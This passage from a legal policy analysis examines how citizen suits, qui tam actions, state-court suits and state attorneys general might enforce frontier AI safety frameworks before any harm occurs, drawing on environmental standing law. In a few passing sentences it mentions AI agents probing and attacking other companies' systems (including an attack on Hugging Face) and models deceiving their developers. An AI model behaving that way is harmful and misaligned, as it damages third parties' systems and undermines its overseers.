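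The judge had also found no proof that the mercury damaged the river. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court required an injury to the plaintiffs rather than to the river, so the case does not let people sue over a breach that has hurt nobody. Kenneth Lee Curtis, a member of Friends of the Earth, lived half a mile from the incinerator. The Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of Scrap* quotes his affidavit, which said that the river looked and smelled polluted, and that he would have liked to fish, camp, swim and picnic there but stayed away because he worried about the discharges. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for seven justices, held that his concern was reasonable and that losing the use of the river was an injury. He did not have to prove that the mercury would have made him ill.

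Laidlaw also argued that a penalty paid to the Treasury does nothing for Curtis. Ginsburg answered that penalties help nearby residents like him by discouraging the polluter from violating the law again. That reasoning depends on the violations still going on when the groups sued. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the groups' lawyer counted another 36 violations after the complaint.

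### Suing too late

In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act does not allow citizen suits over wholly past violations. Gwaltney, a Virginia meatpacker, had repeatedly violated its water permit until May 1984, and two environmental groups sued that June. The Court read the statute's phrase "to be in violation" in the present tense, so plaintiffs must allege in good faith that the violation is continuous or intermittent, meaning that the polluter is reasonably likely to pollute again.

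*Gwaltney* interpreted a statute, which Congress can change. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them. *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) is a much bigger obstacle because it rests on the Constitution. A Chicago steel company had failed for years to file public reports on the hazardous chemicals it stored and released. It filed all the overdue reports after an environmental group sent notice but before the group sued. The Court held that no remedy a judge could order would help the group. The reports were already public, penalties would go to the Treasury, and nobody alleged that the company was likely to file late again. A penalty could therefore offer only the "psychic satisfaction" of seeing a lawbreaker punished. The group could not rely on its legal costs either, because a plaintiff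 cannot create standing by suing for the cost of the suit.

Curtis and the Chicago group both asked for penalties that neither would receive. When Curtis's suit began, he still lived beside an incinerator that was violating its permit, whereas the Chicago group already had the reports it wanted when it sued.

### Fifteen years against Exxon

A well-funded defendant can greatly slow even a winning citizen suit. Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over air pollution from its refinery and chemical plant in Baytown, Texas. In 2017 the trial judge found 16,386 days of violation and imposed a $19.95 million penalty (Sierra Club, *Federal Judge Rejects Exxon's Request to Reduce Record Setting $20 Million Clean Air Act Penalty*, 2017).

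The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, sent the case back in 2020. It required the groups to show standing for each violation they wanted penalized, which meant linking particular releases to the smoke, odors and breathing trouble their members described. The judge reconsidered and lowered the penalty to $14.25 million in 2021. In December 2024 the full Fifth Circuit, with all 17 judges sitting, upheld that figure, according to the Sierra Club's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals rules against Exxon for fourth time* (2024). The judges disagreed on the reasons, and Mealey's *Exxon's Petition For Review Of $14.25M CAA Penalty Denied By High Court* (2025) calls the court "fractured". KWBU (2025) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's appeal on June 30, 2025, so the penalty stands.

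Exxon's penalty is the largest that any court has imposed in a Clean Air Act citizen suit, and it works out at about $870 per day of violation. That is a weak deterrent for a company of Exxon's size, though the legal bills and publicity add to it. A fifteen-year case would also be very slow by AI standards, because a developer could replace the model at issue many times before the court decided whether it had been safe to release.

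### Who lives by the river?

Suppose Congress copied the environmental model and let citizens sue to enforce compliance with a published AI safety framework. A plaintiff would need to be in a position similar to that of Curtis, who lived near a pipe that was discharging pollutants unlawfully. But a missing AI safeguard usually affects no one until its absence leads to an accident.

The Supreme Court has relied on this distinction. The lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* had changed how they worked because they feared surveillance, and they compared themselves to the neighbors in *Laidlaw*. The Court replied that nobody in *Laidlaw* disputed that the unlawful discharges were happening, so it only had to ask whether the neighbors had reacted reasonably. The *Clapper* plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. A woman who goes offline because she has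 read about a missing misalignment safeguard is in the same position as the *Clapper* plaintiffs.

A customer has a better argument. Suppose a clinic wants to connect a model to its patient records but won't, because the developer released the model without a safeguard promised in the developer's framework. Like Curtis, the clinic is giving up something it wants because of an ongoing violation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, accepted similar reasoning in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018). It let a shopper seek an injunction over wipes that she said were falsely labeled flushable, because she wanted to buy them again and couldn't trust the label. Several other appeals courts are less receptive to such claims. A developer would also point out that the clinic can buy a model from another company, whereas Curtis had only one river near his house.

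The closest match is probably a company whose systems the developer's agents keep probing. For example, a hosting company's logs might show a developer's agents probing its network every week without getting in, and the company might have taken one of its services offline as a precaution. The probes are like the mercury, and the offline service is like the stretch of river that Curtis avoided. The company would not have to wait for a successful attack like the one on Hugging Face before suing. But there may be very few companies in this position, and there might be no such warning before a model causes a catastrophe.

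### A draft about unsafe deployment

A first draft of the law might let any person sue a large frontier developer that is violating its published framework, if the violation affects or may affect that person's systems, property or safety. The hosting company could probably sue under it, provided it could connect the probes to the missing safeguard.

Timing would be a serious problem. Each day that the model stays available without the safeguard is arguably a new violation, so *Gwaltney* is no obstacle at first. But the developer has 60 days after the notice to withdraw the model, and it could then release a successor with the same gap a few months later. The plaintiff would have to show that this was likely, and a judge may not treat two models as one continuing violation. Congress could write the Clean Air Act's language on repeated violations into the law, but a court would still need something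 to remedy under *Steel Co.*

The developer could also use the 60 days to rewrite its framework, which SB 53 allows. A careful drafter would provide that revisions do not apply to models already released. The drafter would also include an exception to the waiting period for urgent dangers, like the one for toxic discharges, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face took only days to do so.

Proof is likely to be the biggest difficulty. In a mercury pollution case, a group can compare the level the polluter has to report with the limit in its permit. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what "in conjunction with" meant and whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI admitted it could not measure definitively. A group could spend years and a great deal of money on a question like that and lose. It would also be unable to get some of the best evidence, because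 under SB 53 developers send their summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Citizen suits would work much better for duties that a developer has clearly either met or not, such as running a named test before release.

The bar on suing while the government is prosecuting would also need thought. The Clean Water Act bars a citizen suit only if the government is suing to require compliance with the same standard. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, so if an AI law copied that rule, his case probably wouldn't stop someone from suing over the framework itself. OpenAI would then have to fight two plaintiffs over much the same events.

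### A draft about a missing document

A second draft could avoid the question of danger by letting people sue a developer that fails to publish its framework or the safety assessment required with each new model. The plaintiff would rely on informational injury, the harm of being denied information that a law entitles her to.

The main precedent is *FEC v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organization, as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held, 6-3, that the voters had standing. They said they would use the information to evaluate candidates, and the Court found that lacking it was a concrete injury even though every other voter lacked it too. This precedent is very attractive for AI cases because the plaintiff doesn't have to live near a hazard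 or estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

*TransUnion* made the argument harder. The class members who had received their information in the wrong format had not been denied it, and Kavanaugh added that they had identified no "downstream consequences" from the failure. He quoted an appeals court's view that an informational injury with no adverse effects does not satisfy Article III. In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and some neighboring states, tried to reconcile this with *Akins*. It held that a plaintiff must connect the missing information to some adverse effect of the kind the statute was meant to prevent. The would-be tenants had standing because RealPage, a screening company, had not told them where its information came from, which made errors in their reports harder to correct.

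The clinic could meet that test fairly easily, since it needs the safety assessment to decide whether to connect the model to its patient records, but someone who is merely curious could not. The Midas Project is somewhere in between. It has a practical use for the documents because its work is checking them, and *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* does not clearly rule out its claim. The Court noted there, citing *Akins*, that the medical associations had not claimed any legal right to the information they wanted.

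Whether a citizen suit over an unpublished AI assessment could succeed would depend heavily on why Congress required publication. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit rejected a suit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group seeking to make a federal commission produce a privacy assessment before collecting voter data. The court decided that Congress had required such assessments to protect the people whose data the government collects, and that the group was not one of them. An AI law should therefore state that developers must publish their assessments so that customers, researchers and the public can judge the risk for themselves.

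The Midas Project's September complaint about missing risk ratings suits this draft better than its other complaints do. If a federal law clearly required OpenAI to publish the ratings, a judge could decide the case by comparing the law with what the company had put online.

*Steel Co.* would still limit what such a suit could achieve. A developer could wait for the notice, publish the document on the 59th day and leave the court with nothing to remedy. It could do the same with the next model, although a pattern of lateness would eventually help a plaintiff argue that the violation was likely to recur. The group would have to pay for its own research and for the notice. The second draft would therefore help watchdogs obtain documents but rarely let them punish delay. It is still worth having and is more likely than the first draft to survive in court, but it can't make a developer follow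 a framework after publishing it.

### Whether private enforcement usurps the President's role

Besides standing, citizen suits raise a constitutional problem under Article II, which makes the President responsible for executing the laws. In his *Laidlaw* dissent, which Thomas joined, Scalia argued that letting private groups pursue public penalties gives them part of that responsibility. Kennedy joined the majority but wrote separately that such suits raise difficult separation-of-powers questions, which he thought the case did not present, as the Federalist Society notes. Kavanaugh raised the concern again in *TransUnion*, objecting that private plaintiffs "are not accountable to the people".

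The objection has some force for AI. A President might decide not to penalize a developer because the government depends on its models or because he is negotiating with a foreign power about them. A private group, which voters could not remove, could undo that decision for reasons of its own.

The best reply to the Article II argument is that the executive branch keeps a good deal of control. It gets notice of every suit and can displace the plaintiff by bringing its own case. Under the Clean Water Act, the Justice Department also has 45 days to review any proposed consent judgment. The plaintiff must have an injury to sue, so she is protecting an interest of her own, and she can only enforce duties that Congress enacted and a President usually signed. The Justice Department welcomed the *Laidlaw* decision and said it strengthened every American's right to a clean environment. Lower courts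 have generally rejected the Article II argument.

However, all five justices in the *TransUnion* majority joined the Court after *Laidlaw*, so the present majority might not side with Ginsburg. The argument is strongest against penalties, which punish a wrong to the public, and weakest against an injunction that protects the plaintiff herself. A cautious drafter could let private plaintiffs seek injunctions and legal fees and leave penalties to the government, though this would weaken deterrence.

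### The "vigilante" objection

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a Progressive Policy Institute paper, Goldberg and Hansen argue against private enforcement on practical grounds. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They call suits by uninjured plaintiffs "vigilante actions" and think that lawyers who profit from penalties will look for trivial violations. Their main example is an Illinois law on fingerprints and other biometric data, which lets people seek $1,000 per violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue over a violation alone, without showing further harm. Cases rose from 9 in the year before the ruling to 134 in the year after, and White Castle, a fast-food chain, faced potential liability of $17 billion for scanning its workers' fingerprints.

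Goldberg and Hansen also cite a study finding that plaintiffs in these class actions received an average of $506 and their lawyers $11.5 million. This appears to compare one worker's payment with a whole legal team's fee, so it exaggerates the imbalance, but the law clearly created a lucrative business for lawyers.

The Clean Water Act removes most of the incentive for abusive litigation because penalties go to the Treasury, so plaintiffs can't collect $1,000 per fingerprint. Goldberg and Hansen want governments to let companies fix violations before facing penalties, and they report that Bonta's office achieved compliance in 75 percent of the privacy cases in which it sent a notice to cure. The Act's 60-day notice gives companies much the same opportunity. Frontier developers are also few and rich, so they are harder to frighten into a settlement than the small businesses in most stories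 of abusive litigation.

Water-law plaintiffs have found other ways to make money, though. The National Law Review describes groups that search public databases for violations, send template notices and count on defendants to settle rather than pay for a defense. Some of the money goes to legal fees and some to environmental projects in place of penalties. Public data and strict liability make these suits workable, but also easy to mass-produce. An AI law could require plaintiffs to publish every settlement, including those they reach before suing, which would at least expose the practice.

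In *Laidlaw*, the government let the company draft the complaint against itself, so government enforcement may not be the alternative that Goldberg and Hansen assume. In *Harris County Attorney Menefee Responds to Supreme Court Decision Rejecting ExxonMobil Appeal* (2025), the Harris County Attorney's Office, which enforces environmental law in the Texas county where the refinery stands, celebrated the private plaintiffs' victory. Governments may also lack the staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner, for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the proposal would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

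On balance, the policy objection seems a good reason to model private suits closely on the Clean Water Act rather than to rule them out. It would be much stronger against a law that paid plaintiffs a bounty for each violation.

### What legislators have proposed

No major frontier AI bill appears to have included a true citizen suit, which lets a person enforce a safety duty before a breach has done any damage. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement of its safety duties to the attorney general, as does New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models (BillTrack50, 2025). SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also relied on suits by the attorney general, according to LegiPlex.

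Other proposals let private people sue, but only after an injury. Senator Marsha Blackburn's federal bill would allow them to hold developers liable for harms from defective products, CFO Dive reported. The text from her office puts the duty to take part in an evaluation program for advanced AI under a separate title with its own penalties. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes class actions, but these would come after a catastrophe because the bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Under a Michigan bill on chatbots for children, families would have to show actual harm, while the attorney general could seek a penalty without it, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*.

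The closest equivalent to a citizen suit may be the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4509* (2026), which covers anyone who has trained an AI model, not just frontier developers. It would require a safety protocol, forbid deployments that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let "a person injured by a violation of this section" sue for damages and court orders. A generous judge might count the lost use of something as an injury, as Ginsburg did. But "this section" is the enforcement section, and the safety duties are in the section before it, so read literally, the bill gives private plaintiffs no duties to enforce.

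## Can private enforcers use state courts or sue on the government's behalf?

Minnesota's bill would send private plaintiffs to state court, where Article III does not apply. The leading decision is *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Congress had given Arizona land to support its public schools, on condition that the state advertise leases and charge at least the appraised value. An Arizona law let mining companies lease the land without meeting either condition. Some taxpayers and a teachers' association sued in state court and won in the Arizona Supreme Court.

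The mining companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which they could do because the judgment threatened their leases. Four of the eight justices who took part thought a federal trial court would have dismissed the suit at the start, because nobody could tell whether a richer school fund would lower anyone's taxes or raise a teacher's pay. The Court held that the Arizona courts were free to hear it anyway, because state courts don't have to follow Article III, even when they interpret federal law, unless Congress has reserved the subject for federal courts. The companies lost, so the taxpayers got a Supreme Court ruling that they could not have obtained by starting in federal court.

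Elmendorf (2001) saw *ASARCO* as an underappreciated opening for environmentalists at a time when stricter standing rules were keeping them out of federal court. Justice Thomas made a similar point in his *TransUnion* dissent, warning that the company's win might be a "pyrrhic victory" because consumers could bring the same claims in state court. A federal version of SB 53 could therefore let the woman in Ohio sue in an Ohio court, if Ohio's rules allowed it. She might still face the Article II objection, because she would be enforcing federal law even in state court. A state AI law also avoids that objection, since the President has no duty to execute California's statutes.

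Each state sets its own standing rules. Texas courts apply essentially the test in *Lujan*, and New York courts also generally require an injury in fact. North Carolina doesn't require one when the legislature has created a right to sue. In 2021 its supreme court let a politician's campaign committee sue over an advertisement that allegedly broke a disclosure rule, even though he had won the election. That precedent would strongly support a watchdog trying to make a developer publish its framework, but the watchdog would first need a state law giving it the right to sue.

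Illinois is somewhere in between. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued after an amusement park took her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. She alleged that the park had not given the written notice or obtained the written consent that state law requires, but not that anyone had misused the print. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation itself was enough to sue, reasoning that making people wait for further harm would defeat a law meant to prevent it. The decision led to the surge of biometric cases that Goldberg and Hansen criticize.

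That is a strong argument for pre-harm enforcement, but the Illinois statute gave the boy personal rights over his own thumbprint, whereas a developer owes its duty to follow a safety framework to the public at large. If an AI law let any "person aggrieved" sue, as the Illinois law does, judges would have to decide who was aggrieved by a missing safeguard.

### When the developer moves the case

A company sued in state court will often try to remove the case, which means transferring it to federal court. It can usually do so if the claim arises under federal law, or if the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake. But the company then has to show that the federal court has jurisdiction, including that the plaintiff has standing. If the plaintiff lacks standing, federal law requires the judge to remand the case, which means sending it back to state court.

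Some companies have tried to get cases dismissed by removing them to federal court. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), customers sued a parking company in state court for printing their credit cards' expiration dates on receipts. The company removed the case and then asked the federal judge to dismiss it because nobody had been hurt. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ordered the case back to state court.

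Plaintiffs can also plan for this. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), people suing a facial recognition company under the Illinois biometric law deliberately claimed no injury beyond the violation itself. To keep the case in federal court, Clearview had to argue that its own conduct had injured them. It failed, and the case returned to state court. A frontier developer in the same position would have to argue that its model had put the plaintiff in real danger, which it would be reluctant to do.

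AI companies often can't remove a case from state court to federal court. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California, and a company sued in its home state usually can't remove a claim that rests only on state law. If it lost in the California courts, it could ask the U.S. Supreme Court to review a federal defense, such as preemption or free speech, but not the state courts' reading of the AI law.

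### Enforcing Proposition 65 without an injury

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, already lets uninjured people enforce a safety duty in state court. It requires businesses with at least 10 employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm, and it forbids those businesses to release the chemicals into drinking water. Anyone may sue "in the public interest" without showing that the chemical harmed them or even that they came into contact with it.

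GovBuddy's *AB 2577* (2026) reproduces the enforcement rules. A private enforcer must notify the company, the attorney general and local prosecutors, then wait 60 days before suing. If she alleges a missing warning, she must attach a certificate of merit stating that she believes the case is sound and that a qualified person has reviewed the evidence of exposure. If the attorney general thinks the case has no merit, he must tell both sides in writing. She cannot sue if a public prosecutor is already diligently pursuing the violation. The court can order the company to comply and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The enforcer keeps 25 percent of the penalty and the state gets the rest.

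Proposition 65's notice period and bar on duplicate suits resemble the Clean Water Act's, but under that act a plaintiff needs an injury and keeps none of the penalty. Proposition 65 is also unusual in that once the enforcer proves that the company exposed people to the chemical, the company must prove that the exposure was low enough not to need a warning. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), from the state's main business lobby, calls this "guilty until proven innocent".

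A similar rule could decide an AI case. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, neither side could prove whether the model had long-range autonomy. If the law made OpenAI prove that the model lacked this ability, the company would probably lose. That outcome seems reasonable for a developer that chose to release a model it can't fully assess, though it might push the company to promise less in its framework.

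### Who gets the money

Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) counted more than 2,600 private notices of violation under Proposition 65 in roughly the first half of 2026. The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* lists annual summaries only up to 2019, so the more recent settlement figures below come from CalChamber, which attributes them to the attorney general's data.

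| Year | Settlements | Total paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 829 | $35.2 million | $42,000 |
| 2019 | 898 | $29.8 million | $33,000 |
| 2022 | more than 890 | more than $26 million | about $29,000 |
| 2024 | more than 1,300 | more than $101 million | about $78,000 |

Most of the money from private Proposition 65 settlements goes to lawyers. In 2019, attorney's fees and costs made up 76 percent of the total, or about $22.7 million, and civil penalties made up 18 percent, according to the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Executive Summary 2019 Private Settlements*. The enforcers' bounty, a quarter of those penalties, would have been only about $1.3 million. Removing it would therefore leave most of the financial incentive in place, as the template notices under the Clean Water Act also suggest.

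These figures don't measure whether the settlements made anyone safer. The California Attorney General warned in the 2018 summary that many settlements also require companies to change their conduct, which a table of payments doesn't record. Bonta, who enforces the law, credits the law with getting companies to remove lead and other toxic chemicals from products including infant formula, children's jewelry and artificial turf, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577* (2026). He doesn't separate the effect of private suits from that of public ones, but his praise carries some weight because he has spent years objecting to what private lawyers charge.

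One of those objections concerned a case against Walmart over lead. LexBlog reports that the plaintiff's lawyers had sent well over 300 similar notices since 2020 and collected at least $7,079,750 in fees and costs from their lead settlements. They settled the Walmart case within four months of the notice, without litigation and using largely template documents. The court agreed with the attorney general that the lawyers had not justified their fees.

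Judges sometimes approve settlements over the attorney general's objections, though. The California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026) describes four settlements that he opposed, three of which the courts approved. In a 2024 case about Bumble Bee's canned fish, he argued that the settlement let mercury exposure increase without any warning to consumers. In a 2012 case about propane tanks, he objected that the promised warnings would never reach the people who used them. In the third case, the judge approved the fees after writing in a tentative ruling that they appeared excessive. These examples show that a private enforcer can give up protections for the public in a settlement, but they don't show how common this is, because the attorney general sponsored the bill they support.

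The bill became law on September 27, 2026. Courts must find that a settlement provides a public benefit before they approve it, and they will presume that it does if it reduces exposure or adds a missing warning. If the fees are the only problem, a judge can approve the rest of the settlement and reconsider the fees separately. Plaintiffs already had to report every settlement to the attorney general, including those that never reach a court. He can publicly criticize these, as the California Attorney General (2026) noted in a July letter to lawyers.

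An AI law on this model would attract far fewer mass-produced claims than Proposition 65, which covers businesses in many industries, because only a handful of companies are large frontier developers. Weak settlements are a more serious worry, because a group might accept a vaguer safety framework and a payment for its lawyers, and a judge would struggle to tell whether the public had gained anything. Experts might disagree completely about whether a revised safeguard stops a model from deceiving its developer, which is harder to measure than mercury in a can of tuna. The attorney general would need people who could advise the court on that question.

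### How California narrowed its unfair competition law

California also once let almost anyone enforce its Unfair Competition Law. A person who had lost nothing could sue a business on behalf of the general public. Because the law treats a violation of most other statutes as unfair competition, that person could also enforce many statutes that gave them no right to sue. In the early 2000s, the Trevor Law Group used the law to demand settlements from hundreds of car repair shops and other small businesses, often over minor paperwork violations. The scandal helped opponents of these suits pass Proposition 64 in 2004. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

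In 2004, California voters limited private suits over unfair business practices to people who had lost money or property, but they did not add an injury requirement to Proposition 65. A Californian can therefore still sue over a missing chemical warning even if she was never exposed to the chemical. Anyone proposing private suits under an AI law should expect opponents to bring up the Trevor Law Group, which used the earlier unfair-practices rules to press small businesses for settlements.

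This requirement is less strict than it sounds. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization loses money or property when it spends staff time responding to an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as that time isn't simply preparation for the lawsuit. This is much more generous than the federal rule in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, so the hours the Midas Project spends reading system cards might count in California.

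That helps explain why the four nonprofits that sued OpenAI and other developers in November relied on the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff under that law can't collect civil penalties but can ask for an injunction. In principle, a group could use it to enforce SB 53 by arguing that a developer that ignores its safety framework is competing unlawfully. The developer would answer that the Legislature meant to leave those duties to the attorney general. SB 53 expressly reserves only the penalties for him, so the group has a respectable argument, but no appellate court has ruled on it.

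### Borrowing the government's injury

A private person who has lost nothing can sometimes sue in federal court through a qui tam suit, which she brings in the government's name for a share of what it recovers. Most of these suits use the False Claims Act, which punishes people who defraud the United States. According to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025), the government can take over the case, and the private plaintiff, or relator, then usually gets 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds. If the government declines, she can continue the case alone and receive 25 to 30 percent.

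The Supreme Court explained why relators have standing in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer at Vermont's environmental agency, claimed that it had exaggerated its employees' hours to get more federal grant money. Justice Scalia wrote that his hope of a reward did not give him standing, because the reward was only a byproduct of suing. But the United States had been injured, and Congress had in effect assigned part of its claim to Stevens, much as a creditor can sell a debt. Scalia also relied on the long history of such suits in England and early America. (Stevens lost anyway, because the Court held that private relators can't use the act against a state agency.)

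The government in that case had allegedly lost money. It usually loses none when a developer breaks its own safety framework, so a qui tam suit over an AI safety duty would need a different injury. Scalia wrote that a violation of federal law also injures the government's sovereignty, but he described the government as assigning its claim for damages. Whether Congress can assign the sovereign injury alone is therefore open to argument.

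The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, accepted something close to this in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010). A patent lawyer sued over bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s, under a law that let anyone sue over false patent markings and keep half the fine. The court held that the violation injured the United States and that this injury gave him standing. On that reasoning, Congress could let a relator sue over a missing AI safeguard before it hurt anyone. But lawyers had filed so many suits over expired patents that in 2011 Congress let only the government sue for the penalty. A Supreme Court suspicious of uninjured plaintiffs might also decide that Scalia's reasoning applies only when the government has lost money.

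### Zafirov and the challenge under Article II

*Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* recently put all qui tam suits in doubt, on grounds other than standing. Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor, accused her employer and several insurers of exaggerating patients' illnesses to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to take over, and she litigated the case herself for five years. In September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, dismissed it. She held that a relator exercises enough federal power to be an officer of the United States. The Constitution requires the President, a department head or a court to appoint such officers, and Mizelle wrote that Zafirov had instead "appointed herself".

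The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed her ruling on September 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026), the court reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, but a relator's role lasts for one case. A relator draws no salary, gets paid only if she wins, and has no automatic successor when she leaves. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) lists four other appeals courts that had already rejected such challenges.

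Qui tam suits still face constitutional challenges. The Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether they take away the President's executive power or his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and sent both questions back to the trial court, as the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo* (2026) explains. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that other challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. Justice Thomas has questioned these suits since 2023, and Justice Kavanaugh has indicated that he would like the Supreme Court to consider the issue.

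The government has defended qui tam suits against these challenges, partly because they bring in a lot of money. It also keeps considerable control over them. In *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can step into a relator's case and seek to have it dismissed over her objection, and that judges should nearly always grant such requests. This control weakens the claim that relators usurp the President's role, but it also means a President who wanted to protect an AI company could probably end a relator's suit against it.

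### When a safety claim becomes fraud

The False Claims Act can already apply to some false statements about AI safety. Suppose a federal agency buys access to a model under a contract that requires the developer to follow its published safety framework. The developer bills the agency and certifies that it has installed every safeguard, although its managers know one is missing. An engineer who knows this could sue on the government's behalf, as a relator, before the model hurt anyone, because the government has paid for something it did not get. The developer could owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

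Illumina's settlement is a useful comparison. In July 2025, the company agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies genetic sequencing machines with vulnerable software while claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. It did not admit liability. The Justice Department contended that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million.

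The relator would have to connect a false statement in a public system card to a claim for federal money and show that the statement mattered to the decision to pay. That would be hard if the agency learned about the missing safeguard and kept paying in full. She would also have to show that the developer knew its statement was false, or at least acted recklessly. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.3-Codex to an agency, its published explanation of what "in conjunction with" meant would help it on both points. But the Supreme Court held in *SuperValu* (2023) that knowledge depends on what a company actually believed, so internal emails expressing doubt about that explanation could still support the relator's case.

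The Midas Project would make a poor relator. The act generally blocks suits based on allegations that have already appeared in the news, unless the relator has independent knowledge that adds something important. An engineer with access to internal records would be in a much better position to sue.

The amount at stake depends on the contract. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Triple damages on a $1 loss would be $3, although the penalty for each false claim was then at least $14,000. A large defense contract could expose a developer to far more. A relator can't sue over a model that the government doesn't buy, however dangerous it is.

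### What SB 53's whistleblowers can sue over

If the developer fires the engineer for reporting the missing safeguard, she may have a separate claim under SB 53, provided her job involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

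Under the act, if a fired employee shows that her report contributed to the firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons to fire her anyway. She can ask for a quick order to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the court can make the developer pay her lawyers if she wins.

But her suit remedies what the company did to her career. She might win even if the model had every safeguard, provided her belief was reasonable. A company could also break its framework without giving any employee grounds to sue, as long as it didn't mistreat those who complained. A judge who ruled for the engineer could protect her job without ordering the developer to add the safeguard or withdraw the model. To get either of those results, she would have to persuade the attorney general to act on her report.

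## What powers do state attorneys general have before an injury?

A state attorney general can sue to enforce state law without finding anyone who has been hurt. Article III's requirement that a plaintiff show an injury applies only in federal courts, and a state that enforces its own law is protecting its own interest. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the Supreme Court described the power to create and enforce a legal code as one of a state's sovereign interests. A company that breaks state law therefore gives the state grounds to sue, even if the breach affects nobody else. In California, the attorney general brings such a suit in the name of "the People".

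A developer would also struggle to move the case to federal court. A state is not a citizen of any state, so the developer can't use the removal rule for parties from different states. Federal preemption is a defense, and a federal defense does not ordinarily allow removal.

### When a state goes to federal court

A state needs standing if it sues in federal court to enforce a federal law or to challenge the federal government, but the Supreme Court lets states rely on some injuries that a private person could not.

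In *Snapp*, Puerto Rico sued Virginia apple growers for turning away Puerto Rican workers and hiring Jamaicans, although federal rules put American workers first. Fewer than 800 temporary jobs were at stake, but the Court let Puerto Rico sue as *parens patriae*, that is, on behalf of its residents' general welfare. To sue in this capacity, a state must assert a "quasi-sovereign" interest, such as its residents' health or economic well-being, and not just lend its name to private claims. It must also allege an injury to a substantial part of its population, which can include indirect effects. Its case is stronger if the problem is one it would normally address by passing a law.

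*Snapp* would help if Congress let states enforce a federal version of SB 53. A danger to everyone in Ohio looks like a generalized grievance when one resident sues over it, but the state's attorney general can assert an interest in protecting all residents. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that they saw an "imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). That language would suit such a case, but a state would still have to prove that the harm was imminent. *Snapp* helps less with that because the Puerto Rican workers in that case had already lost the jobs.

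In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court held, 5-4, that the state had standing because rising seas were already taking coastal land it owned, and because Congress had created a right to challenge such refusals. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that states deserve "special solicitude" when courts assess their standing. He accepted that regulating new American cars would only slow global warming, but the Court still found standing. A state could use that reasoning against the objection that restraining one AI developer barely reduces the total risk.

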